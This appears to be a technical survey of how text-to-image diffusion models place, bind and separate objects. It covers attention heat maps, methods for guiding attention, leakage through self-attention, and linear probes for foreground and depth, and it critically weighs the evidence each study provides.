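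*Seg4Diff* provides one direct check on whether sharper maps lead to better placement. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3 a little further, rewarding attention maps in layer 9 that matched hand-drawn or automatically produced outlines of objects. They ran this training separately on 10,000 images from each of two datasets, COCO and SA-1B. With COCO, segmentation improved on four of the five datasets tested, and the T2I-CompBench++ score for binding textures to the right objects rose from 0.720 to 0.726. However, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations fell from 0.244 to 0.230, and the score for three-dimensional ones fell from 0.332 to 0.323. Training with SA-1B also lowered both relation scores. The differences are small and the training did not target relations, but making the maps fit objects more closely did not improve the model's placement of those objects.

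## What overlapping heat maps say about attributes, actions and merged objects

Researchers compare the heat maps of two words from the same prompt to diagnose misplaced attributes and merged objects. The maps for "red" and "square" should cover the same place if the model has attached the colour to the right object, while the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" should lie apart if it has drawn two separate animals. Several repair methods work by changing these maps. Merging matters for spatial relations too, since many of the failed pictures for position prompts in *Draw and Tell* had one object on top of the other.

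### Grammar and overlap

Tang and colleagues used DAAM, their method of adding up a word's attention maps, to study how grammar relates to the picture. They generated pictures for 1,000 random COCO captions, made a map for every word, and ran a parser to find which words depend on which. In "a black dog chases a ball", for instance, "black" depends on "dog", while "dog" and "ball" depend on "chases". They took 8,000 word pairs from the ten most common kinds of dependency.

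For each pair, they turned both maps into outlines and computed three measures: the IoU, the share of the dependent word's outline that lies inside the outline of the word it depends on, and the share of that second outline that lies inside the first. If the outline for "ball" covers 40 patches, the outline for "chases" covers 100, and 30 patches belong to both, the IoU is 30/110, or 27%. The outline for "chases" contains 75% of the outline for "ball", while the outline for "ball" contains only 30% of the outline for "chases". The gap of 45 points means that the verb's map largely contains the noun's.

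| Pair (dependent word first) | IoU (%) | First outline inside second (%) | Second outline inside first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 47.5 | 65.1 | 66.1 |
| Object and its verb | 55.4 | 75.6 | 46.3 |
| Subject and its verb | 52.2 | 76.4 | 63.9 |
| Adjective and its noun | 51.1 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 38.2 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| Preposition and its noun | 36.9 | 51.7 | 58.1 |
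| Two words for the same thing | 66.6 | 84.8 | 77.4 |

Verbs' maps tend to contain the maps of their objects (a gap of 29 points) and, less strongly, of their subjects (12 points). Tang and colleagues suggest that a verb describes its participants together with their surroundings. Adjectives' maps spread beyond those of their nouns, with a gap of 15 points. This surprised Tang and colleagues, because a physical object should contain its own colour.

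These gaps mostly reflect differences in outline size. Both shares have the same overlap in the numerator, so dividing one by the other gives the relative size of the two outlines. Verbs' outlines are roughly 1.6 times as large as those of their objects, and adjectives' outlines are about 1.2 times as large as those of their nouns. A larger outline covers more of any other outline, and even unrelated words' outlines cover about two-thirds of each other. Because DAAM's threshold is relative, a word with faint, even attention also gets a large outline, so an adjective that appears to spread across the picture may only have a weak map.

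The IoU for adjectives and their nouns is only about four points higher than for unrelated words, so it is a poor test of whether the model has matched them. Nouns joined by "and" overlap less than unrelated words, as expected for objects in separate places. Prepositions overlap even less with the nouns they introduce. In "on a table", the map for "on" is evidently not concentrated on the table, but this comparison leaves out the object that is supposed to be on the table, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles the relation.

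### Similar nouns and spreading adjectives

Tang and colleagues suspected that the remaining overlap between joined nouns came partly from objects getting mixed up. To test this, they grouped 28 of COCO's objects using WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning, and built 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". About half paired two nouns from the same category, and the rest paired unrelated ones, such as "a cake and a bus". For each generated picture, three people marked which of the 28 objects they could see.

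Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew both objects for 52% of the similar pairs and 61% of the dissimilar ones. The average IoU between the two nouns' maps was 46.7 for similar pairs and 22.9 for dissimilar ones. Accuracy fell steeply as overlap rose. When the IoU was 40 or less, 72% to 78% of the pictures were correct, depending on whether the nouns were similar, compared with 10% to 36% when it was 60 or more.

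This correlation is strong, but the causation could run in either direction. If the model draws a zebra and no giraffe, the image tokens on the zebra will match the word "zebra" and will probably match "giraffe" better than the tokens on the grass do. Both maps then cover the zebra, so the failure causes the overlap. Similarity between the words also raised the overlap by itself, even in correct pictures. Similar pairs had twice as much overlap as dissimilar ones, but their accuracy was only nine points lower, so much of the overlap is unrelated to merging.

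Tang and colleagues tested adjectives in a small experiment by changing one word in a prompt while keeping every attention map fixed. The prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" produced a shed that was far from clean. Replacing "rusty" with "metallic" made the shed grey, and replacing it with "wooden" made the shed wooden. In a prompt about a ball rolling down a hill, the hill was covered in blades of grass when the ball was "spiky" and had flatter ground when it was "smooth". Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street behind it.

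The adjectives therefore affected more than the objects they described, but three sets of example pictures can't show how often this happens or whether the broad maps caused it. The maps stayed fixed, so the change must have come from the content the words supplied. The text encoder may already have mixed some of "rusty" into the vector for "shed". The model may also have learned that rusty shovels tend to be in rusty sheds, which Tang and colleagues point out isn't necessarily a mistake.

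### Copying maps to keep a layout

The technique that let Tang and colleagues hold the maps fixed comes from Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. They wanted to edit a picture by editing its prompt. Changing "lemon cake" to another kind of cake usually produces a completely different composition, even with the same seed. Prompt-to-Prompt runs the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step, it replaces the new prompt's attention weights with the old prompt's and keeps the new prompt's values:

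output = M_old V_new

M_old contains the old weights, and V_new contains the new values. Each image token therefore reads from the same positions in the prompt as before but receives different content, so the new cake appears with the old cake's shape and position.

Hertz and colleagues demonstrated this on Imagen, a model from Google. Copying the maps at every step can constrain the picture too much. In one example, the new prompt replaced a bicycle with a car, but the picture still showed a bicycle. They therefore let the program stop copying partway through and use the new prompt's own maps for the remaining steps, since the early steps mostly settle the composition. Copying only the maps for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while everything around it changed. Multiplying the weights for "fluffy" by a number between −2 and 2 made a ball less or more fluffy.

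These edits are much stronger evidence that heat maps affect layout than the segmentation scores are, because changing the maps changed the layout. But the maps don't determine the layout alone, since the method also needs the same starting noise for both prompts. It also copies a whole pattern of attention at once, so it doesn't test whether reducing the overlap between two words' maps would keep their objects separate.

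### Strengthening a neglected word

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, tackled prompts such as "a cat and a frog" for which Stable Diffusion leaves out one of the objects. They observed that nothing in the model guarantees that every noun will get substantial attention somewhere in the picture. Their method enforces this during generation, without retraining:

1. Run the denoiser and average the attention maps from all the heads in the layers that work on a 16 by 16 grid.
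2. Leave out the start token, an attention sink, and apply a softmax to the remaining words.
3. Blur each noun's map slightly, so that a single bright patch isn't enough, and find its highest value.
4. Adjust the latent image to raise the highest value of the most neglected noun, then continue with the denoising step.

In symbols, where A_s is the map for noun s, z is the latent and α is the size of the adjustment:

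L = max over nouns of (1 − max A_s)

z′ = z − α∇L

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss L fastest, so the program moves the latent in the opposite direction. If the peaks for "cat" and "frog" are 0.7 and 0.2, their losses are 0.3 and 0.8, and the program tries to raise the peak for "frog". It adjusts the latent in the first 25 of 50 steps. At three early points, it repeats the adjustment until both peaks reach a required minimum, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8.

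The loss has no term for overlap, but it still tends to separate the nouns. The weights at each patch sum to one across the words, so "cat" and "frog" can't both have a weight of 0.8 at the same patch. Meeting the final minimum therefore requires a different patch for each noun.

Chefer and colleagues showed 65 people sets of pictures from four methods and asked which set best matched the prompt. For prompts with two animals, Attend-and-Excite received 90.7% of the votes and plain Stable Diffusion 2.3%. For the two kinds of prompt that included coloured objects, Attend-and-Excite received 77% to 78%. Chefer and colleagues also found that a noun's map is misleading when its object is missing. In a picture with a cat but no frog, the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant areas, so low overlap between the maps wouldn't mean that the model had kept two animals apart.

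### Matching adjectives to nouns

Attend-and-Excite strengthens nouns and ignores their adjectives. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, introduced SynGen, which uses a parser to find each noun's modifiers and then adjusts the latent to bring their maps together. To compare two maps, it rescales each to sum to one over the picture and computes a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

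dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A log(A/B) + ½ Σ B log(B/A)

The sums run over the positions in the picture. Suppose the picture has just two halves, and the prompt is "a red crown and a golden strawberry". If the shares of attention on the left half are 0.8 for "red", 0.7 for "crown" and 0.2 for "strawberry", the distance from "red" to "crown" is about 0.03 and the distance from "red" to "strawberry" is about 0.83. That is the pattern SynGen aims for. Its loss is

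L = Σ dist(m, n) − Σ mean over u of ½ [dist(m, u) + dist(u, n)]

The sums run over every modifier m and its noun n, and u is each word outside that noun's group. Lowering the first term pulls "red" towards "crown", while the second term pushes both away from "golden", "strawberry" and the rest of the prompt.

Rassin and colleagues had people check images generated from 177 of the Attend-and-Excite prompts. The table gives the percentage of attributes that appeared on the right object, the percentage that appeared on a wrong one, and the percentage of objects that were missing. An attribute counts in both of the first two columns if it appears on both the right object and a wrong one.

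| Method | Attribute on right object (%) | Attribute on wrong object (%) | Objects missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.0 | 68.6 | 20.6 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 81.9 | 63.8 | 1.4 |
| SynGen | 94.8 | 23.8 | 2.8 |

Chefer and colleagues argued that restoring a missing object should also fix its colour, because the text encoder has already passed information from "blue" to "cat". The middle column suggests that much of the improvement has a simpler explanation, which is that an attribute can't appear on the right object if that object is missing. Attend-and-Excite hardly reduced the number of attributes on wrong objects, while SynGen cut it by about two-thirds. On a harder set with unusual and multiple modifiers, such as "a pink spotted panda", SynGen raised the share of correctly placed attributes from 47.8% to 74.9%.

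One experiment tested each half of the loss separately. For 100 prompts, raters chose the picture that best matched the description. A majority preferred the full loss for 27% of prompts, plain Stable Diffusion for 4%, the version that only pushed the maps of unrelated words apart for 3%, and the version that only aligned adjectives' maps with their nouns' for none. No version won a majority for the other 66%. Aligning the maps for "red" and "crown" evidently helps little if the maps for the strawberry's words can still cover the same area, and in the examples the version that only aligned maps left objects out.

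Although these results are large, SynGen and Attend-and-Excite provide less direct evidence about the maps than Prompt-to-Prompt, because they use the maps to calculate a change to the latent instead of editing the maps themselves. That change affects every later layer, including the layers in which image tokens attend to one another, so it may separate the emerging objects in other ways besides separating their maps.

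Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, come closer to a direct test. Their focused cross-attention prevents an adjective from receiving any attention outside its noun's region:

softmax((F + QKᵀ)/√d) V

F is minus infinity wherever the noun's map, rescaled from 0 to 1, falls below a threshold, which makes the weight there exactly zero after the softmax. Elsewhere, F is zero. The method finds the noun's region in an unmodified first run, and it keeps over 99% of its accuracy when that run stops after 10% of the steps. Trusca and colleagues report that the mask reduced the spread of attributes to other objects. Because they changed the attention weights directly, this is better evidence that an adjective's broad map helps to put its colour in the wrong place.

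### Guidance in newer models

The experiments so far used cross-attention models that often left objects out. Models with joint attention provide similar maps in a less convenient form. *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* (2024) extracts them from Stable Diffusion 3 by averaging the text-to-image and image-to-text attention. Each word has two maps because the prompt enters the model once through CLIP and once through T5.

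Bill, Simsar and Hofmann (2025), in *FOCUS*, tested several of these losses on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Their own loss treats each map as a probability distribution over the picture:

f = ½ × average D(maps of one object) + ½ × (1 − D(mean maps of all objects))

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It is rescaled so that 0 means the maps are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The loss is zero when all the maps for "dachshund" are identical and none of them overlaps the maps for "corgi".

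The 150 test prompts named two to four objects each, and half of them used similar objects, such as a black bear and a brown bear. Fifty people made 2,000 comparisons between pairs of pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the FOCUS loss won 58% of its comparisons, Attend-and-Excite 53% and the unmodified model 45%. On FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 54%, 49% and 46%.

These gains are modest. On a combined score from six automatic measures, FOCUS improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 4.3 on average, but the standard deviation across prompts and seeds was 85.9, so the guidance must have made many pictures worse. The averages are also slightly inflated, because Bill and colleagues tried ten strengths for each method and reported the best. Separating the maps appears to help newer models a little, but it doesn't fix most of their remaining errors.

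More recent proposals add relations to the loss. Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026), in *CoBind*, compute the centre of each object's map and penalise the model if the centres are in the wrong order. For "a cube to the left of a sphere", the penalty is

max(0, x_cube − x_sphere + margin)

where x is the horizontal position of each centre. The penalty disappears once the cube's centre is far enough to the left. CoBind applies such penalties early in generation and works on attributes in the middle steps. Its result tables show large improvements, but the paper also contains unfinished passages, including a promise that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed". Those numbers are therefore not usable as evidence that the method works.

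### Leakage between objects

Another account attributes much of the merging to self-attention, in which image tokens attend to one another. Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) argue in *Be Yourself* that similar objects produce similar queries. The image tokens for a hamster and a squirrel therefore receive much the same content from the words, and also receive content from each other. Features leak between the animals even if each occupies a separate part of the image.

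They first examined the queries in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, reducing each query to two numbers to plot it. When the model drew a kitten and a puppy in separate pictures, their queries overlapped slightly. The queries for a hamster and a squirrel were thoroughly mixed, even though these animals were also in separate pictures and couldn't have influenced each other. When the model drew each pair together, the puppy had a kitten's raised ears and triangular nose, and the squirrel had the hamster's pink feet.

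Leakage can occur even between objects that differ in meaning. A lizard and a piece of fruit with similar textures had mixed queries only in the high-resolution layers, which mainly control appearance. In another picture, self-attention maps showed that image tokens on a crab's eyes and legs attended to a frog's eyes and legs, and vice versa. Both animals ended up with a crab's colour and a frog's toe pads, although Dahary and colleagues describe the two as generally dissimilar in meaning.

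Their remedy, Bounded Attention, asks the user to draw a box for each object and then blocks attention between them:

softmax(QKᵀ + M)

The mask M is minus infinity for blocked pairs and zero for the rest, so an image token in the hamster's region can't attend to the squirrel's region or to the word "squirrel". With the mask, the model drew two recognisable animals even though their queries remained mixed. An earlier layout method pushed the queries apart instead, which could damage the image. In one picture, the puppy lost its face. These results suggest that similar queries lead to merging only if information can pass between the objects.

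Other work connects self-attention with leakage. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured how strongly the image tokens of one character responded to other parts of the picture. With two characters, the average response per token was 0.117 for the other character and 0.104 for the background. With three, it was 0.136 and 0.100. These figures show only that self-attention links the characters, not that it causes leakage. In *Storybooth* (2025), an intervention that let the frames of a picture story share self-attention kept characters more consistent but increased the leakage between them, producing a cat with a dog's facial features.

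Repairing self-attention hasn't produced a clear advantage in newer models. Bill and colleagues also tested Self-Cross Guidance, which adjusts both word maps and self-attention. It raised the combined score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 4.9, compared with 4.3 for FOCUS, and the two methods tied at about 2.0 on FLUX.1-dev. Scores vary so much between pictures that the difference on Stable Diffusion 3.5 means little. Self-Cross Guidance also left visible artefacts, so its scores may reflect damage from a crude adjustment as much as the importance of self-attention.

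### What could separate the explanations

Overlapping maps and merged objects may also have a common cause. Similar nouns have similar text vectors, so their keys would draw attention to the same places and their values would supply similar content there. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) provides some evidence that the text encoder matters. Its adjustments to attention tended to help Stable Diffusion more, while rewording the prompt tended to help Sana more. For colours, rewording helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as it helped Sana. Sana's text encoder is the language model Gemma, which may represent such instructions better than Stable Diffusion's CLIP does. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder.

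The starting noise is another possible cause. A particular seed may favour one large object in the middle of the picture, which would make the nouns' maps overlap and leave no room for a second animal. *CoCoNO* (2024) tries to repair such seeds by optimising the noise before generation begins. It reports that an earlier method of this type, InitNO, could produce strong word maps that didn't overlap and still leave objects missing or mixed. If so, overlap between the maps can't be the only cause of mixing. CoCoNO therefore also matches each noun to its own segment of the self-attention map.

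A direct test would generate pictures of, say, a hamster and a squirrel from the same seeds under four conditions:

- leaving the model unchanged;
- forcing the two words' maps into separate regions while leaving self-attention alone;
- blocking self-attention between those regions while leaving the word maps alone;
- making both changes.

Separating the word maps should prevent the merging if their overlap causes it, but if the leakage runs through self-attention, blocking that route should work better. Dahary and colleagues maintain that the two kinds of leakage reinforce each other and that fixing one isn't enough. If they're right, only making both changes should produce a large improvement. Bounded Attention makes both and also supplies the layout, so researchers can't tell from its successes how much each part contributes. If the animals still merged with both routes blocked, similar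 text vectors would become the more likely explanation, which researchers could test by encoding "hamster" and "squirrel" separately.

Measuring overlap only in the first few steps, across many seeds and with equally similar pairs of nouns, would further test whether overlap predicts merging before either animal is visible. In FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, the blocking experiment would need an extra control, because stopping the hamster's image tokens from attending to the squirrel's would automatically increase their attention weights on everything else, including the prompt.

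## Objects and depth in the hidden activations

Each heat map is computed for a word in the prompt, but much of a picture's layout doesn't correspond to any word. The prompt "a car in the street" doesn't specify how far away the car is or which parts of the picture are background, so the denoiser must determine both. To learn how it does this, researchers have trained probes on the hidden activations and grouped image tokens by similarity.

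### Probes for foreground and depth

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 had learned anything about three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures. They generated 1,000 pictures, each with a new prompt and seed and 15 denoising steps. They discarded explicit and distorted pictures, those without depth (such as comic art), and those without a recognisable main object. They trained the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

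Two other networks produced the labels. TRACER outlines salient objects, the ones that stand out to a viewer, and MiDaS estimates how near each pixel is relative to the rest of the scene. Chen and colleagues then trained a separate pair of linear probes for each of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. For a position with activation a, the probes compute

foreground or background = softmax(W a)

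depth = w · a

where W and w are the learned weights. In a layer that works on a 16 by 16 grid, a has 1,280 entries and each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. The same weights apply everywhere, and the probe receives one position at a time, so each activation has to indicate by itself whether its position belongs to the foreground.

The score for the mask is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area of two regions divided by the sum of their areas:

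Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Dice gives imperfect masks higher scores than IoU does. For example, a mask with an IoU of 0.63 has a Dice coefficient of 0.77. The depth score is the root mean squared error. MiDaS gives only relative depth, so the errors are mainly useful for comparison with one another.

| Activations | Step (of 15) | Foreground, Dice (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
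|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Untrained denoiser | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The VAE (variational autoencoder) converts between latents and pixels. Probing one of its layers tests how much of the layout a linear probe can find in the latent without the denoiser.

The gap between the trained and untrained denoisers shows that training made foreground and depth much easier to extract. However, the untrained denoiser's mask score of 0.30 is easy to beat, because marking the whole picture as foreground scores 0.46 when an object covers 30% of it. The VAE is a tougher comparison at step 15, since a linear probe can find most of the foreground in a finished latent, scoring 0.71. The denoiser's advantage over the VAE is much larger for depth, and for both properties at step 5.

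Convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring positions, gave weaker results than self-attention layers. Their results improved where the U-Net had shrunk the grid to 8 by 8, so that a small neighbourhood covered much of the picture. Chen and colleagues infer that representing depth requires information from across the whole scene.

### Whether the layout is hidden early on

At step 5, the decoded latent still looks like noise to a person, but the mask probe is already close to its highest accuracy. In some examples it outlines the main object at step 2. TRACER found no object in these early decoded images, and in one example MiDaS failed until step 11.

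These comparisons don't establish that the model has a layout it has yet to express, because the noisy latent isn't the model's best guess at the picture. Removing all the predicted noise at once gives an estimate of the finished latent:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ) ε̂) / √ᾱ

Here x_t is the noisy latent, ε̂ is the predicted noise, and ᾱ rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent. Chen and colleagues decoded x_t, which still contains some noise. At the same step, x̂₀, the estimate of the clean latent, might already show a blurred car in the right place.

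Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested this idea on models that generate human movement instead of pictures. He recorded 9,000 motions from three models and trained predictors of physical properties, such as balance, on two sets of inputs: the model's own estimate alone, and the estimate together with a layer's activations. The quantity of interest is

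gain = R²(estimate + layer) − R²(estimate)

where R² is the share of the variation that a predictor explains. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the activations of one model already predicted the final balance with an R² of 0.84. But adding a layer to the estimate gained at most 0.01 for balance, and the same was true for whether the body was in the air, which Ghorbani scored with a different measure. The only clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the layers of two of the models added about 0.08 early on. That advantage faded as denoising continued.

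If image models behave the same way, the early mask reflects a rough picture already present in the denoiser's output. The activations would still contain the layout, but it wouldn't appear there earlier than in the model's own estimate. Running TRACER and MiDaS on decoded estimates, and training equally flexible probes on them, would test this.

The VAE's poor depth scores need similar care. MiDaS estimates depth from the finished picture alone, so the picture must contain depth cues. The error of 0.84 means only that a linear probe can't extract depth from that layer. Ghorbani reports a related result for the video model Wan 2.1. Earlier work had found that a linear probe on the clean latent couldn't distinguish physically plausible clips from implausible ones. After a fixed calculation of the size of local changes between frames, a linear readout ranked 78% of pairs correctly.

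The denoiser may make scattered evidence easier to read by gathering it at a single position. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports a similar effect in video diffusion transformers. Probes recovered the strength of gravity with an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12 from one frame of the clean latent. They reached 0.41 to 0.81 from the transformer's activations for the same frame, because the network had combined information from several frames.

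### Moving an object through its activations

To test whether the model uses these representations, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and checked whether the picture followed. For the foreground mask, the procedure was:

1. Generate a picture normally and outline its main object with TRACER.
2. Shift the outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and by 90 to 120 pixels vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide.
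3. Start again with the same prompt and seed, and pause the denoiser when a chosen layer has computed its activations.
4. Keep the probe's weights fixed and adjust the activations by gradient descent until the probe predicts the shifted outline.
5. Put the altered activations back and let generation continue.
6. Outline the main object in the new picture and compare it with the shifted outline.

They applied steps 3 to 5 to the self-attention layers in the half of the U-Net that restores resolution, at each of the first five denoising steps. Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 interventions. The median Dice coefficient between the new object and the shifted outline was 0.69. It would have been 0.46 even without intervention, because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline.

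For depth, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way and altered all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps. The resulting images had a median depth error of 0.63 against the shifted map, compared with 1.02 for the original images. Intervening at more steps had almost no further effect on the mask and didn't improve the depth results. Changes made only late in generation couldn't move objects effectively.

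This is much stronger evidence than the probe scores, because the prompt and the noise stayed the same and general damage to the network would be unlikely to put an object in a chosen place. The result doesn't show that the model normally positions objects the same way, since the program altered many layers at several steps until each probe produced the desired output. The match was also far from exact, with half of the interventions scoring below 0.69.

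The mask probe seems to have learned a general distinction between foreground and background. Because the probe is linear and has two outputs, its gradient at every position lies along one direction, the difference between the foreground and background weights. The optimiser rescales the gradient's entries, but the intervention essentially adds "foreground" in one place and removes it from another. That direction is the same for a motorbike and a chair, so the kind of object that appears in the new place must depend on something else, such as the prompt.

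Shifting a depth map sideways also leaves the order of near and far unchanged. In a few pictures, Chen and colleagues instead copied one object's depth map to another part of the scene and then made the copy more distant. A second object appeared there, and in some pictures greater depth made it blurrier. In one picture it also became smaller, but this is weaker evidence that the model applied perspective, because the researchers had already shrunk it in the depth map they imposed.

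### From a foreground to separate objects

A foreground mask doesn't distinguish individual objects. Two cats sitting side by side form one foreground region, and a probe that only classifies pixels as foreground or background couldn't separate them even if the activations did. A depth map distinguishes a near cat from a far one, but not two cats at the same distance. Neither map includes relations such as support or viewing direction.

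Self-attention offers a way to divide the foreground further. Tian, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment*, observed that each image token has its own map of where it attends in the picture, and that tokens on the same thing tend to have similar maps. Their method, DiffSeg, turns this into a segmentation:

1. Pass a photograph through Stable Diffusion 1.4 once, without a prompt, with the step number set as if a little noise remained.
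2. Average the heads, enlarge the maps from all 16 self-attention layers to 64 by 64, and combine them, giving more weight to the finer layers.
3. Take the maps of 256 evenly spaced positions, and average each with every map that differs from it by less than a threshold. The measure of difference is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SynGen also uses.
4. Merge the resulting maps with one another by the same rule, in two more rounds.
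5. Assign each pixel to the merged map with the highest value there.

DiffSeg reached a mean IoU of 43.6 on COCO-Stuff-27, where everything in a photograph is sorted into 27 broad categories, compared with 28.2 for STEGO. K-means, a standard clustering method, scored 34.7 on the same attention maps even when given the correct number of regions for each photograph. On the Cityscapes street scenes, DiffSeg and STEGO were nearly level, at 21.2 and 21.0.

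These scores don't measure whether the maps separate individuals, because two people belong to the same category. Tian and colleagues describe the regions as "object groups", and in one of their photographs two people form a single group. This fits Dahary and colleagues' findings on leakage, where image tokens on similar animals also attend to one another.

In *Make It Count*, Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024) looked for activations that distinguish copies of the same object, which a model would presumably need to draw exactly six cats. They reduced SDXL's self-attention features to a few dimensions, displayed them as colours, and compared layers and steps by eye. Most layers didn't clearly separate the copies, but in one layer, in the half of the U-Net that restores resolution, each copy had its own colour. This separation became reliable about halfway through the noise schedule.

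Their method, CountGen, uses this layer to count objects before the picture is finished. It finds the object's region from the heat map for its noun, then clusters the features inside that region and counts each cluster as one object. If there are too many clusters, it removes the smallest. If there are too few, a small network adds another object to the layout, such as a sixth kitten at the end of a row of five. Binyamin and colleagues trained this network on about 10,000 pairs of SDXL layouts that differed by one object. CountGen then generates the picture again. As it does so, it adjusts the latent so that the noun's heat map fits the new layout, and it blocks self-attention from the background to the objects.

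On 200 prompts that asked for two to ten objects, people found the correct number in 54% of CountGen's pictures and 26% of SDXL's. On 218 prompts from another benchmark, the figures were 48% and 29%.

Only part of this gain depends on the special layer. CountGen first corrects the layout and then imposes it on the picture. Replacing either stage with a simpler substitute gave an accuracy of 42% or 44% on the 200 prompts, depending on the stage. Replacing both gave 30%, with layouts that had the right number of objects in random positions. The features may also differ between copies partly because they encode position. Two identical cats on opposite sides of a picture would then form separate clusters even if the model did not represent them as separate objects. Comparing copies that touch with distant parts of one large object would help to distinguish the effect of position from that of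 object identity.

The timing also raises doubt about whether these features determine how many objects appear. Chen and colleagues could move objects only by intervening early in generation, whereas SDXL's copies of an object became clearly distinct halfway through. If both findings hold in the same model, the features may only distinguish objects whose places are already settled. CountGen's design is consistent with this, because it restarts the image after correcting the number of objects.

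*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) also suggests that much of the image is settled early in generation. On a synthetic dataset, larger models and more training data did not improve counting and sometimes made it worse, but building the intended number into the starting noise helped substantially. *CountSteer* (2025) reports that activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 shift consistently depending on whether the image will contain the requested number of objects, but steering them improved accuracy by only about 4%.

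### What carries over to diffusion transformers

All the experiments described so far on foregrounds, groups and copies used U-Nets. Diffusion transformers keep the same number of image tokens throughout, so they have no coarse layer in which a few positions summarise the scene.

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, used a few channels of FLUX.2 [klein]'s activations to roughly separate foreground from background. A channel is one entry of an activation vector, and a few channels have much larger values than the rest. For each picture, the researchers took the 12 channels with the largest average size in a layer and divided the image tokens into two clusters using only those values. They labelled the cluster with the higher values as foreground. Over 1,600 prompts, the mean IoU between this foreground and the main object's outline, as drawn by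 another network, peaked at about 0.5 in layer 10. The 12 smallest channels scored about 0.2, and random channels fell in between.

This mask is coarser than Chen and colleagues' (for a single picture, a Dice coefficient of 0.85 equals an IoU of 0.74), but finding it didn't require training a probe. It comes from the last denoising step, so it doesn't show that the foreground appears early.

Turri and colleagues also set the largest channels to zero in five transformer models, which severely damaged the pictures. Zeroing the same number of small channels had little effect, but this comparison is weak because zeroing large values changes the activations far more. In a more informative test, they ran two prompts from the same noise and copied the large channels from the first run into the second, changing image tokens only in the foreground region. The second picture moved towards the first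 prompt's subject but kept much of its own prompt's content. In these transformers, the channels that mark out the foreground therefore also help to determine what appears in it.

*MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) also recovered depth, by training decoders on activations from FLUX.1-dev without changing the model's weights. Its depth error on generated pictures was 0.229, compared with 0.441 for DatasetDM, an earlier system based on Stable Diffusion's U-Net, though each system was tested on its own pictures. Using activations from four denoising timesteps instead of one improved segmentation by up to 28.7 points of mean IoU, which suggests that early and late activations contain different information.

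However, their decoders have about 36 million weights in total, while each of Chen and colleagues' depth probes has at most 1,280. A decoder that large can work out depth from ordinary visual cues, so its success doesn't show that FLUX represents depth in a simple linear form. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied shallow readouts to video models and found that the best video generators contained strong 3D information, sometimes more than models trained specifically for 3D tasks.

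For separate objects, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TRACE*, compared both kinds of denoiser directly. They passed photographs through each model without a prompt and measured how much the self-attention maps changed between noise levels. The change peaked at a similar point in five models, and at that point the maps showed boundaries between neighbouring objects, even objects of the same kind. To draw a boundary, the program compares the attention maps on opposite sides of each position:

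edge(i, j) = KL(A below ‖ A above) + KL(A right ‖ A left)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each A is the attention map of a neighbouring token. The maps are nearly the same inside an object, so the score is low there and rises across a boundary.

Jo and colleagues used these edges to split the masks from ProMerge, a method that often merges adjacent objects. They measured average precision, which is higher when a method finds each object separately with an accurate mask. On COCO, ProMerge alone scored 3.1 out of 100. Edges from the peak raised this to 4.8, compared with only 3.2 for edges from a noise level chosen without regard to the peak. They then trained each model a little further to predict its own edges, which gave the scores below.

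| Model | Type | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 6.8 |
| SDXL | U-Net | 7.4 |
| PixArt-α | diffusion transformer | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | diffusion transformer | 8.2 |
| FLUX.1 | diffusion transformer | 8.3 |
| DINOv3 | vision model, no diffusion | 4.3 |

Transformers therefore also represent the boundaries between individual objects, and the newest denoisers score slightly better. But the scores are still low, and part of each score comes from the extra training. The method also starts from photographs, in which the objects are already separate, so it can't show how a model keeps two objects apart while generating them.

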